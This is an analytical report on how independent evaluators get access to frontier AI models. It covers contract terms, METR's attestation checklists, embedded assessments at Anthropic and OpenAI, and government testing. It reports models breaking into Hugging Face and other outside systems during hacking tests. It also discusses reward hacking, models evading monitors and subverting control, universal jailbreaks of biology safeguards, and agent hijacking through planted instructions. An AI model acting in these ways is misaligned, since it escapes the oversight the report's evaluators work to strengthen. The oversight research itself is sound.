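The institute's July 2025 survey asked companies about their terms for outside testers and published answers from Zhipu AI (now Z.ai), xAI and OpenAI. xAI said it had not commissioned any independent tests before release, so it skipped the questions about terms. Zhipu AI and OpenAI described arrangements quite different from each other.

| July 2025 | Zhipu AI | OpenAI |
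|---|---|---|
| Deepest access | Safety filters off | Helpful-only or base model |
| Longest continuous access | More than three weeks | More than two weeks |
| Query limits | None | Higher than for the public, but capped |
| Logging of tests | To be agreed with the testers | Zero data retention on request, if technically feasible |
| Independent publication | Allowed, both with and without company review | Free for tests of the released model; approval needed for earlier results |
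| Publication by the company | Testers' reports, including a promise to reproduce one without redactions | Excerpts and summaries, with the final say over system cards |

Zhipu's terms look better in most respects. It was the only company to promise to reproduce an independent report in its model card without redactions. But it also wrote that it "intend[ed] to share" the model with testers it preferred not to name, so its answers may describe planned tests rather than past ones.

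Five companies answered the survey for the next edition, according to *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025). Five also answered for the newest edition, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July. xAI was not among them, and Z.ai reported no outside testing before release. No company that answered the publication question in 2026 repeated the promise of an unredacted report.

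| July 2026 | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside testers named | Eight, including METR, Irregular and two government institutes | UK AISI, with a reference to its system cards | Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis | Eight, including Apollo Research and SecureBio |
| Deepest access | Helpful-only or base model, plus visible chain of thought | No answer | Filters off in the tester's subject | Helpful-only or base model |
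| Query limits | Higher than for the public, but capped | No answer | Higher than for the public, but capped | Higher than for the public, but capped |
| Logging of tests | Zero data retention on request, if feasible | No answer | None | No answer |
| Publication | As in 2025, but some findings stay internal | Independent, after company review; company summary | Company summary only | No answer |

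OpenAI and one other company said that their longest tests lasted more than two weeks. OpenAI's terms had barely changed in a year, but it now stated that some findings stay internal. It explained that some testers, including government ones, prefer not to share their full results, so developers are not the only ones who keep findings out of the public record.

Google DeepMind reported the most restrictive publication terms. It writes a high-level summary of the testers' findings and has the final say over what appears in its own documents. It also said it made very minor fine-tuning changes to Gemini 3.1 Pro between testing and release. Under a clause like the one in OpenAI's researcher agreement, even a small change could matter, because a result from the tested version would no longer be a result from the public version.

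OpenAI also told the institute that outsiders finished testing only after the company's staff had begun using the model widely, so the results came too late to inform the decision to allow that use.

### Facts a tester can't check

Some conclusions depend on facts that only the developer knows. A low score on a dangerous task is reassuring only if the model performed as well as it could, the tester had good tools and the developer hadn't seen much higher scores itself. When METR evaluated GPT-5, it gave OpenAI a list of questions about these facts, which METR's *Progress Report* (2025) calls an "assurance checklist". OpenAI's answers made METR more confident that its measurements weren't misleading, but they were attestations that METR couldn't check.

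METR used the same approach for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max three months later and published a summary of OpenAI's answers. The last column of this table adds the kind of record that could confirm each answer.

| What METR needed to assume | What OpenAI asserted | What could confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| Training had not encouraged the model to hide relevant information | It had not suppressed relevant capabilities or directly trained the model to hide misaligned reasoning | Training data and reward functions |
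| METR's results agreed with OpenAI's own evidence | It knew of nothing that directly contradicted METR's core results, and had shared any tools known to improve performance drastically | Internal test reports |
| The model had no unexpectedly easy way to sabotage safety work | It did not rely on the model for critical safety functions, and people oversaw any security-critical work | Logs of internal use |

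METR had not verified these statements and assumed they were true. It asked for them on November 5 and had the most critical ones by November 10.

The exact wording of such statements matters. A statement that there was no "direct" training pressure to hide reasoning doesn't rule out indirect pressure, such as rewarding answers that only look honest. Similarly, a promise to share tools that "drastically" improve performance doesn't cover tools that improve it moderately. Readers can't examine the original wording for GPT-5 because the checklist's specific language was removed from the public report, according to an online comment by METR's Lucas Sato.

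An attestation is still more useful than no statement. If a company makes a specific false statement, an employee or a leaked document can later contradict it, which gives the company a reason to be careful. An attestation offers much less protection against honest mistakes, because the people who fill in the checklist may not realise that a training method has taught the model to conceal things. An outside tester might have looked for that.

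Confidential information can also affect a report's main conclusion. In METR's worst-case projection, OpenAI's models would have a time horizon of about 13 hours and 25 minutes by April 2026. METR then adopted a more cautious limit of 20 hours, partly because of information OpenAI had shared in confidence. Readers can follow the published projection, but they have to trust METR that the confidential information supports the limit.

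### Does the right to approve distort the record?

METR's report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max opens with a note that OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to review and approve the report. METR understood informally that the review would cover confidentiality and intellectual property, not conclusions about risk. METR did not change its conclusions or tone as a result of the review. But OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions that depended on non-public information, so METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust oversight. METR repeated nearly the same note in June 2026 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

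A developer with the right to approve publication may approve reassuring reports more readily than alarming ones. Suppose outsiders run 100 tests and 20 of them find a serious problem. If the developer approves 72 of the 80 reassuring reports and 10 of the 20 alarming ones, 12% of the published reports describe a serious problem, compared with 20% of all the reports. Readers would then get too favourable a picture even if every published report were accurate.

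There is no evidence that OpenAI filters reports in this way. According to Sato, METR removed only the checklist details, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some background on an interim report from its GPT-5 report, and none of the removals affected its conclusions or tone. This is good evidence about that report, but little evidence about how often developers block reports altogether, because readers would never see a note in a blocked report explaining what happened to it.

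But developers have good reasons to want some review. Testers get better access when a developer can trust them with secrets. Beth Barnes, METR's chief executive, said in Transformer's *GPT-5 is no slowdown* that greater access and better methods had allowed "a more meaningful evaluation than with past models". A tester who refused every confidentiality clause would probably get less access, and so have much less to publish.

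Contact with the developer can also prevent mistakes. On November 12, 2025, OpenAI told METR that a bug might have affected results from the checkpoint it was testing, and that METR should ideally rerun its tests. METR collected its main results after that warning and sent OpenAI a preliminary report two days later. Without the warning, METR might have published scores from a faulty model. But OpenAI could have given the same warning without any right to block the report.

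Testers also need to withhold details that would be dangerous to publish. The Canadian AI Safety Institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?* argues that evaluators should state clearly what they are testing for and the context their results apply to. For example, a test that imitates ordinary users supports different conclusions from one that imitates attackers. UK AISI says in its summary of the argument that evaluators can still practise "selective disclosure" by withholding hazardous data and jailbreak methods. Withholding test questions also keeps them out of future training data.

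Testers can keep dangerous methods secret without hiding their conclusions. SecureBio, for example, published no usable recipe when it reported that a version of GPT-5.6 Sol got past a DNA screening program. The need to keep methods secret is therefore a weak reason to let a developer veto conclusions. A fairer contract would let the developer remove specific confidential or dangerous details and comment on errors, while the tester kept the right to publish its overall judgement and to say that it had left something out.

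Readers can also judge a report better if they know whether the developer was involved. METR accepts no payment for its evaluations and labels them "Partnership" or "No company involvement", as with its evaluation of DeepSeek-R1, which had no company involvement. Readers can use the label to decide which reports to check for a note about approval, but they can't tell from it whether a partner influenced the report.

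### Shared rules for testers and developers

A tester who is alone in objecting to a contract may lose the work to a less demanding tester. Shared standards could make that less likely. Transluce's *AI Evaluator Forum* announced a network of independent evaluation organisations and the release of AEF-1, a standard for their work that addresses independence and access. Such a standard has most influence when developers can't easily find qualified testers who will accept less than it requires.

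OpenAI published principles for outside assessors in September 2026. They are based on safety claims, which are specific statements about a model's safety that evidence can test. According to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI wants every claim to specify which risks it covers, when it applies, and what it assumes or leaves out. A safety case combines these claims into an argument that the company is adequately managing the risks of some activity.

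OpenAI wants outsiders to assess its safety cases, test its safeguards with grey-box access, audit its tests for dangerous capabilities and misalignment, and investigate serious incidents. This work need not coincide with a model release. Darth Sahara (2026), in *OpenAI предложила правила внешнего аудита безопасности своих моделей*, lists the seven principles for how it should run:

- an agreed scope and recorded safety claims
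- access in proportion to the task, within limits that protect intellectual property
- transparent methods
- assessors with proven expertise and independence
- protection of confidential information
- practical recommendations for fixing problems
- responsible publication

Agreeing on the scope in advance stops the company from redefining a claim after a test has contradicted it, but it could also restrict the assessor. An assessor hired to test whether safeguards block virology questions might notice that the model gives deceptive answers about its mistakes, and the contract would need to allow the assessor to pursue and report that too.

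The principles give developers time to fix problems before publication and let them request redactions. If the assessor can refuse these requests, developers have less control than under the approval right in OpenAI's 2025 contracts. The embedded pilots that OpenAI began in November 2026 have their own rules on publication and disclosure periods, according to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

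Whether a delay is justified depends on the finding. If an assessor discovers a prompt that gets past the virology classifier, publishing it immediately would help attackers, and waiting a few weeks for a fix does the public little harm. If the assessor discovers that training has rewarded the model for deceiving people, there is no attack to keep secret, and customers keep relying on the model during the delay. A fix could also take months of retraining. A fixed deadline would suit both cases better than waiting until the developer considers the problem solved, since the developer would have time to act but couldn't postpone publication indefinitely.

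## Why do developers limit deeper access, and does work inside the company answer their reasons?

Contracts control what testers may publish, but many testers never get deeper access. A developer that lends out a helpful-only model has to worry about who else might use it. If it shares training data or internal reports, a competitor might learn from them. NTIA's *AI System Access for Researchers and Other Third Parties*, a US government report, recognises both dangers. Testers also take up staff time, often when the company is trying to launch a product.

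### Misuse of a model that doesn't refuse

Anyone who steals a tester's login for a helpful-only model can ask it questions that the public version would refuse. The developer can cancel the login, but perhaps not soon enough. In eight hours at two million tokens a minute, the thief could use up to 960 million tokens, and a detailed answer takes only a few thousand.

Attackers do target testers. In 2026, METR disclosed two security incidents of its own. Attackers stole an API key, and the same people or others later probed METR's public-facing systems systematically. The key worked only for public models, and METR believes nobody reached sensitive information. But METR also had API access to a railfree version of GPT-5.6 Sol that year, so the theft of a different key could have been much more serious.

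Developers can reduce this risk without refusing access. They can issue a key that works only from the tester's own network, has a low spending limit and expires when the test ends. Google DeepMind switches filters off only in the tester's subject, so a thief who stole a cybersecurity tester's login would still face the biology filters. The extra danger is also small if an open model that rarely refuses can already give the same help. This argument is weakest for the newest models, which testers most need to examine.

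### Tests that reached real systems

In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems during a test of their hacking ability. According to its technical report on the incident, OpenAI had disabled certain safeguards so that the results would show the models' true capabilities. A research model that OpenAI used only internally carried out most of the intrusion, with GPT-5.6 Sol also involved. OpenAI attributes the intrusion to the models' attempts to solve the test, which it had meant to keep isolated from the internet. It says the system-level guardrails on its products would have identified the activity as unsafe.

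Other companies had the same problem as OpenAI. Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests, and Meta and Google confirmed similar cases.

These incidents are strong evidence that testing without safeguards can be dangerous even when nobody intends misuse. They are much weaker evidence against outside testers, because OpenAI was running its own test on its own computers when the Hugging Face intrusion happened. Still, a small non-profit might find it even harder to contain such a model. It seems reasonable for a developer to require outsiders to test unguarded agents only on equipment whose security the developer has checked.

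In August, OpenAI tightened its rules and slowed model development while it overhauled its research and training systems, according to Reuters' *OpenAI slows model training to bolster security after Hugging Face hack* (2026). According to Сизов's *OpenAI запроваджує нові запобіжні заходи після витоку даних Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks, then restarted many lower-risk runs but kept its largest planned run on hold. The company also strengthened its network isolation and began monitoring models' tool use, available reasoning and activity logs, aiming to alert staff within 30 minutes of worrying behaviour. The same article says OpenAI's representatives described the measures as partly a response to the hacking ability of its forthcoming Astra model, and not a direct response to the Hugging Face incident.

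By November, OpenAI was monitoring every internal use of its models that involved tools, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026). The company had concluded that isolated environments alone could not contain highly capable models. If that is right, a tester needs monitoring and people who can respond at any hour, as well as an isolated environment, to run such a model safely. Few small organisations can afford that monitoring and staffing.

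OpenAI also let outsiders examine what had gone wrong. When it published *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) on August 26, it linked to a separate investigation by METR. The incident led to tighter security and deeper outside access within about six weeks.

### Trade secrets

A training method that took a company months to develop may be explainable in a single paragraph. Anthropic lists information about computing power and training among the things it can't share publicly, and says that some safety information could also help malicious actors. Testers mostly accept this, and METR called it "very reasonable" for developers to check reports for accidental leaks of intellectual property. The disagreement is over how much else a developer may remove from a report.

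An evaluator who works for several companies could also leak information from one to another. METR has staff at Anthropic and has also agreed to assess OpenAI's models from the inside. Someone who learned about a promising technique at one company might reveal it at the other by asking whether anyone there had tried it. OpenAI has rules for its assessors on disclosing conflicts of interest and on cool-off periods. Evaluators also have a strong reason to be careful, since they could lose access everywhere after one serious leak.

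Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) argue in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* that outside testing has to protect testers' secrets as well as the developer's. These two needs can conflict, as they did when ARC Prize at first declined to run its secret questions on Fable 5.

### Staff time and launch dates

Deep access takes less of the company's labour than one might expect. METR's study of AI-driven acceleration at Anthropic took the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff just over eleven weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). That is about 28 person-weeks, or 1,100 hours. METR held about fifteen interviews with Anthropic's staff. If each took two hours of an employee's time, including preparation, Anthropic's staff would have spent about 30 hours on them.

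Besides the interviews, Anthropic had to spend time arranging access, finding data and deciding what to redact. Senior researchers and lawyers, whose time is scarce, probably did some of this work. A company can also host only so many teams at once, so it has to turn some qualified evaluators away.

Delay is a bigger worry when testers need the finished model. The 20 business days at the bottom of Charnock and colleagues' scale would postpone a launch by four weeks if the developer waited for the results. Testing earlier checkpoints avoids some of that delay, though the model may change afterwards. Assessing the company's training and monitoring avoids nearly all of the delay, because the assessment doesn't have to finish before any particular launch.

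### Interfaces, enclaves and desks

The usual compromise is a controlled interface, an API through which the developer decides which results to return. NTIA notes that this reduces the security risk, since the tester never holds the weights. The interface can also return more than text. For example, a tester could submit a program that compares a model's activations on honest and deceptive answers and receive only the comparison. But testers can run only the analyses that the interface supports, and the developer can see what they run.

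A secure enclave is sealed hardware whose contents even the computer's owner can't read. It can certify which model an endpoint is running, and it could also keep the developer's weights and the tester's questions secret. Each side would load its material in encrypted form, and a program that both had inspected would run the test and release only the score.

A score on a 500-question test contains about nine bits of information (log₂ 501 ≈ 8.97). A model with a trillion parameters stored at eight bits each takes up eight trillion bits, so the tester couldn't learn anything useful about the weights from the score. The tester also couldn't learn much about why the model failed. Full transcripts would help explain the failures but would also reveal more about the model. An enclave therefore suits a secret benchmark such as ARC Prize's much better than an open-ended investigation, in which the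 tester reads each answer before deciding what to try next.

On-site work allows that kind of investigation. Evaluators use the company's laptops in its building, so they can read sensitive documents without taking copies away. They can also ask the person who ran an experiment what a puzzling result means, which they can't do through an interface or enclave. But the company supplies the equipment and decides who comes in, and evaluators who bring their own secret tests may have to run them on machines the company controls.

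### The September promises

Anthropic promised stronger independent assessment of its models and safety practices in September 2026, after details of the Hugging Face incident alarmed the field. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, then pledged on September 12 to give independent evaluators "employee-like access". Elon Musk and the heads of Google DeepMind and Microsoft also called for outside evaluators to work inside AI companies. Anthropic had made a related promise in the White House accord.

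More than 100 researchers and heads of organisations responded on September 18 with an open letter, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They welcomed the idea but argued that embedded evaluations would be credible only if companies met at least five conditions:

- Evaluators control what they write, have no other significant business with the company, and accept no payment that depends on their findings.
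- Each company brings in several organisations with different expertise and lets them explain where they disagree.
- Evaluators can publish their methods, findings and terms, after a time-limited redaction process for a few critical interests, and can speak directly to the company's board.
- The company can't retaliate against them for unflattering conclusions, and their funding doesn't depend on pleasing it.
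- Evaluators get access equivalent to that of highly privileged employees, including private conversations with relevant staff.

Some signatories run or work for evaluation organisations, so they stand to benefit from better terms. But they had also experienced the restrictions they wanted to remove. Jacob Steinhardt, who heads the research lab Transluce, signed the letter in a personal capacity. Two months later, Transluce accepted terms from OpenAI that fall well short of the letter's requests.

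### METR's place at Anthropic

On October 15, Anthropic announced that it had started giving METR employee-like access. The team has six people, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026) reports that METR's staff have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk assessment teams, and that Anthropic encourages its employees to share information with them as they would with colleagues working on the same risks.

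Anthropic can require redactions in narrow categories agreed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture, but it can't veto publication. METR can publicly describe the redactions and say whether it thinks they were justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed. This is much better for readers than OpenAI's 2025 contracts, which gave OpenAI the right to approve whole reports.

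Anthropic compares the arrangement to regulators placing resident examiners in the largest banks. The comparison fits METR's working setup (desks and laptops) better than its authority, because Anthropic chose to invite METR, while a bank can't send its examiners home.

Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators, and has held early discussions with others, including Hugging Face. Anthropic says evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they assess.

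### What METR found, and what readers can check

METR's study of acceleration at Anthropic, published on November 5, gives the best picture so far of what inside access can add. METR's staff began work on August 12, two months before the public announcement. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR's list of what they saw, which included data on pretraining and reinforcement learning, computing power by area, benchmark scores for internal models, and forecasts for a future model.

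METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times the old rate. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. On those estimates, progress without AI's contribution would be about 1.2 times the old rate (2 minus 0.8).

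The main measurement that readers can see uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score.

| Calculation | Growth compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Main estimate for Anthropic's models | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Range under other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Estimate with models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

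METR said the figure of 1.4 may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. Depending on the analysis, the acceleration could be modest or close to threefold.

Mowshowitz argues that someone who looked only at released models could see one jump, at Mythos, and an otherwise unchanged rate of progress. That interpretation is much harder to defend when unreleased internal models are included.

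But readers can't check most of the case. For this study, Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, not just the narrow categories it described in October. It removed most of the evidence that had been most informative for METR's conclusions about risk. METR quotes Anthropic as saying the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". That reason is plausible because the study was about how to make AI research faster, so the evidence might also help a competitor.

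METR could share its highest-level conclusions freely, and it published a table showing which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. It also warned that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were uncertain how to combine it. Deeper access therefore informed METR's judgement, but readers can't tell whether they would have reached the same conclusion.

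Access was more clearly useful when METR compared the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its research significantly, but "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the central estimate in the private version was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but still considered an overall factor above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

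The public statement was consistent with an estimate of 1.97 but also with 1.3, and only someone with the private report could tell which was closer. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the models of July 15 was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

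### OpenAI's four pilots

OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on November 16. Goodfire specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it produces an answer. Each organisation has a separate task, and the work covers alignment and safeguards during training and internal use, according to the scope quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

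A team of six from Apollo Research is working inside OpenAI for four months. They are looking for signs of subversion, meaning attempts by a model to undermine its developers' control over it or its successors. They will check whether training rewards this behaviour, whether tests can provoke it, whether it has occurred in internal use, and whether OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it. For the first stage, OpenAI is providing selected models and checkpoints, training data, monitoring records and contact with researchers. Apollo Research will publish two reports.

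METR will study misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, including failures that the company's own tests may have missed. METR can choose what to investigate within the run and can sample checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records. OpenAI and METR have also provisionally agreed on a test of the company's monitors. This work addresses a gap that METR pointed out after testing GPT-5.6 Sol in June. METR thought that if a later model showed fewer bad tendencies, a conventional test before release couldn't determine whether it had improved or had learned to evade monitoring.

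Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the most detailed terms of the four. Transluce will judge how well OpenAI's internal tests detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how its work is scored. Its staff, each approved by OpenAI, will work on site for six weeks from early December. They can read raw chains of thought from a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, and use some of their own tools. Transluce accepts no payment, but OpenAI covers the computing costs and supplies devices and a workspace.

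Goodfire's researchers will analyse models' internals to help monitor and debug training. Their findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though Goodfire will also publish some. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. The work could make models safer, but the public has less reason to treat it as an independent check.

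The terms differ most in how much the evaluators can see and what the companies can remove.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Roughly that of Anthropic's own risk teams | Selected models, data, records and staff | A handful of models and selected internal tests |
| Redactions | Narrow categories under the October terms, any non-public information in the November study | Confidential information, including evidence for conclusions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information, and no results on internal-only models |
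| What evaluators can say about limits | Whether the redactions seem justified | How the redactions affect the conclusions | Whether restrictions affected the conclusions, and which access requests OpenAI declined |

Transluce's terms let OpenAI "request" redactions, which leaves some doubt about who decides if the two disagree. Transluce can take a dispute to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee, an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. That committee will also receive the unredacted findings.

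The ban on results from internal-only models could hide the most important finding from outsiders, as OpenAI's approval rule for early checkpoints can. These models matter because an internal-only model did most of the damage in the Hugging Face incident. The committee would see the results, so OpenAI's overseers could act, but outsiders couldn't judge whether the overseers should have acted.

### What an employee can tell an evaluator

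Apollo Research can publish what employees tell it only if it can establish the point independently or OpenAI formally attests to it. Suppose an engineer mentions that a monitor missed some activity for two weeks. Apollo Research could check the monitoring records for the gap and report it if the records confirmed it. If they didn't, it could ask OpenAI for an attestation. If OpenAI refused, Apollo Research could report the refusal and how it limited the conclusions, but not what the engineer had said.

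Requiring some confirmation is reasonable, because one employee may be mistaken or know only some of the facts. Letting the company confirm statements about its own failures is harder to justify. The right to report a refusal to confirm helps, but readers would learn only that something remained unconfirmed.

Apollo Research's staff can talk freely only to employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches them, they have to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Suppose five of 100 researchers know about a flaw and OpenAI approves ten at random. The chance that at least one of the ten knows about it is about 42%. OpenAI could raise that chance by approving the people closest to the work. Even then, an employee with a complaint may not want the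 company to know about the conversation.

### Is this employee-level access?

Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors' access was very narrow and that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. She said interviews help evaluators find their blind spots. She also objected that none of the four could read OpenAI's internal Slack, where staff discuss their work. Evaluators can request a specific document only if they know it exists, but by searching old messages they might find a problem that nobody thought to put in a report.

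OpenAI replied that embedded evaluations have no established standards yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It also said assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, described the pilots as "deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models".

Both descriptions can be true. Access to raw chains of thought, unreleased models and records from a major training run is far more than most outside testers have ever had. But the critics are right that the pilots don't deliver what Altman promised, and Transluce says its own access is "not comparable" to an employee's. Apollo Research calls its work a pilot "towards" embedded evaluations, with "scoped rules of access", and considers the right to explain those limits publicly essential.

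A short pilot with narrow access might be a sensible way for both sides to learn, if it leads to something broader. Transluce and OpenAI plan to follow theirs with a more complete assessment in early 2027, but they haven't settled the details. Until they do, Transluce will be writing its first report while negotiating with OpenAI over the next assessment. The open letter's signatories wanted companies to remove this sort of dependence.

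Even full employee access wouldn't make a finding reliable by itself. According to EconoTimes, Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, has argued that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access. Repeating a test is hard when the evidence has to stay inside the company. A company could instead let a second organisation examine the same confidential records and publish whether it agreed with the first. OpenAI has invited four organisations, but their tasks only partly overlap, so many of their findings will depend on one team's reading of evidence that nobody else outside the company has seen.

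## What access do governments get, and what does the law require?

UK AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), have had some of the deepest access of any outside testers, but only through voluntary agreements with developers. A company can change what it shares, and in September 2026 the White House reportedly asked two companies to stop sharing new models with UK AISI.

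### CAISI and ChatGPT Agent

CAISI had been testing what OpenAI's models could do in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry for about a year when it began looking for security holes in ChatGPT Agent in July 2025. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), CAISI got early access to the product, which helped it understand the system's design, and later attacked the released version.

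CAISI found two new flaws in OpenAI's agent. In some circumstances, an attacker could have used them to remotely control the computer systems the agent could reach in a user's session, and to impersonate that user on websites where they had logged in. CAISI first thought that OpenAI's other protections made the flaws useless to an attacker. It then combined the flaws with agent hijacking, in which an attacker plants instructions in material that the agent reads. The full attack worked about half the time. CAISI told OpenAI immediately, and OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

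Because the flaws were in the released product, a skilled outsider with an ordinary account might have found them too. Early access gave CAISI a head start but wasn't obviously essential to finding them. The need for early access is clearer in the British institute's work on biology.

### UK AISI and the biology safeguards

In May 2025, UK AISI began attacking OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse, including those for ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. It was looking for universal jailbreaks, which are single methods that get a model to answer many different harmful requests. OpenAI gave UK AISI several things that customers don't get.

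| What UK AISI received | How it can help a tester |
|---|---|
| Prototypes of new safeguards | Finds flaws before customers depend on the safeguards |
| Helpful-only models | Shows what an answer looks like when the model doesn't refuse |
| OpenAI's internal policy on biological misuse | Shows which requests the safeguards should block |
| The chain of thought of OpenAI's safety monitors | Shows why a monitor missed an attack |
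| Account bans and some safeguards switched off | Lets the tester keep going and attack one layer at a time |

The teams met about once a week. UK AISI attacked a prototype, OpenAI strengthened it, and UK AISI tried again. UK AISI submitted more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. Some led OpenAI to retrain its classifiers, and others exposed faults in the product's configuration that let harmful material pass in or out without moderation.

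OpenAI reports that UK AISI believes the safeguards became substantially stronger. By the end, finding a universal jailbreak took sophisticated techniques and set off many moderation flags.

Those flags matter because UK AISI was working with bans switched off. Suppose each flag carries a 2% chance of a ban, and an attacker sets off 150 flags while developing a jailbreak. The attacker would have about a 5% chance of keeping the account (0.98¹⁵⁰ ≈ 0.05). A determined attacker could open more accounts, so the real protection is weaker than this figure suggests. Still, the number of flaws UK AISI found is a poor estimate of how many an ordinary attacker would find. This kind of access is good for repairing safeguards, but to measure how well they work in practice, a tester should also attack the public endpoint with bans switched on.

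### The request of September 2026

On September 24, 2026, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with UK AISI until the US government had tested them. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). A senior US official said the government wanted to make sure American systems were secure before companies shared them with partners, and that this had been its policy for every new frontier model.

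Anthropic had already withheld Mythos 5.1 from the institute. Anthropic said the model was available only to some US organisations and that the company was working with the government to expand access. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, connects the request with Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which the companies had launched on September 22.

The security argument is reasonable for a model like Mythos 5.1, which few people could use and which could help an attacker find vulnerabilities in American networks. It is much weaker for models already on sale. Withholding a reduced-safeguard version of Opus 5.5 from a British government laboratory might have some security benefit, but anyone could already pay for the ordinary version and start looking for vulnerabilities with it.

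UK AISI could use the ordinary versions too. With a public account, it could measure how well the safeguards resisted attack and how the released models behaved. It could also test the models' abilities in subjects that the safeguards don't restrict, and a government body can afford the large token budgets that such tests need. But it would lose access to the monitor's reasoning and the helpful-only models, its accounts might get banned, and its results would come too late to influence the launch.

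Mythos 5.1 was a harder case because the closest product on sale, Fable 5.1, has classifiers that restrict exploit writing and work on pathogens. A security institute needs to measure a model's ability to do both. When a test triggers as many blocks as SRE Bench did, the bounds on the score the model would get without them are too wide to be much use.

On October 11, the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had reversed its request for the hold, so American developers could again give the institute early access, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). The next day, *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release* (Stan, 2026) reported that Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, had said the institute would keep its access before release. It is unclear whether this included Mythos 5.1.

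The two newspaper reports were 17 days apart, which is longer than the ten business days METR had with Claude Opus 5.5. An interruption that long can use up a model's whole testing window.

### The EU's Code of Practice

European rules come closest to giving outside testers a right of access. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them and reduce serious risks. The voluntary Code of Practice, from July 2025, sets out one way to comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it. Meta refused, so it has to show that it complies in another way.

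Companies that sign must get qualified independent evaluators to test a model for each serious risk, in addition to running their own tests. They can skip the outside tests if the model is at least as safe, for that risk, as one that has already been fully assessed. They can also skip them if they searched early and found nobody qualified, for example after a public call open for 20 business days.

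The Code also describes at least 20 business days as appropriate for the testing itself, for most risks and methods. This is an example of good practice, not a fixed minimum, so a ten-day test isn't automatically a breach. But a developer would need a good reason to make such short tests its normal practice.

The Code's usual standard is "appropriate", which can mean best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative, and the Code doesn't specify what access each of these involves. Charnock and colleagues suggest which of their access levels would suit different releases. Queries and basic information might be enough for a minor update. For a large jump in capability, they suggest adding more information and limited access to the model's internals, such as log-probabilities. They would keep full access to the internals for the biggest advances, or for cases where the release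 decision depends on the result. The EU doesn't have to adopt these proposals. If "best practice" means the best that companies now do, a whole industry that gives testers little access could meet the standard.

The Code is more specific about safeguards, and the access it describes for evaluators includes the version of the model with the fewest safety mitigations, such as a helpful-only model if one exists. A developer that never makes a helpful-only model could therefore offer a model with only the filters turned off, which might still refuse many questions, as GPT-5.5 did in SecureBio's test.

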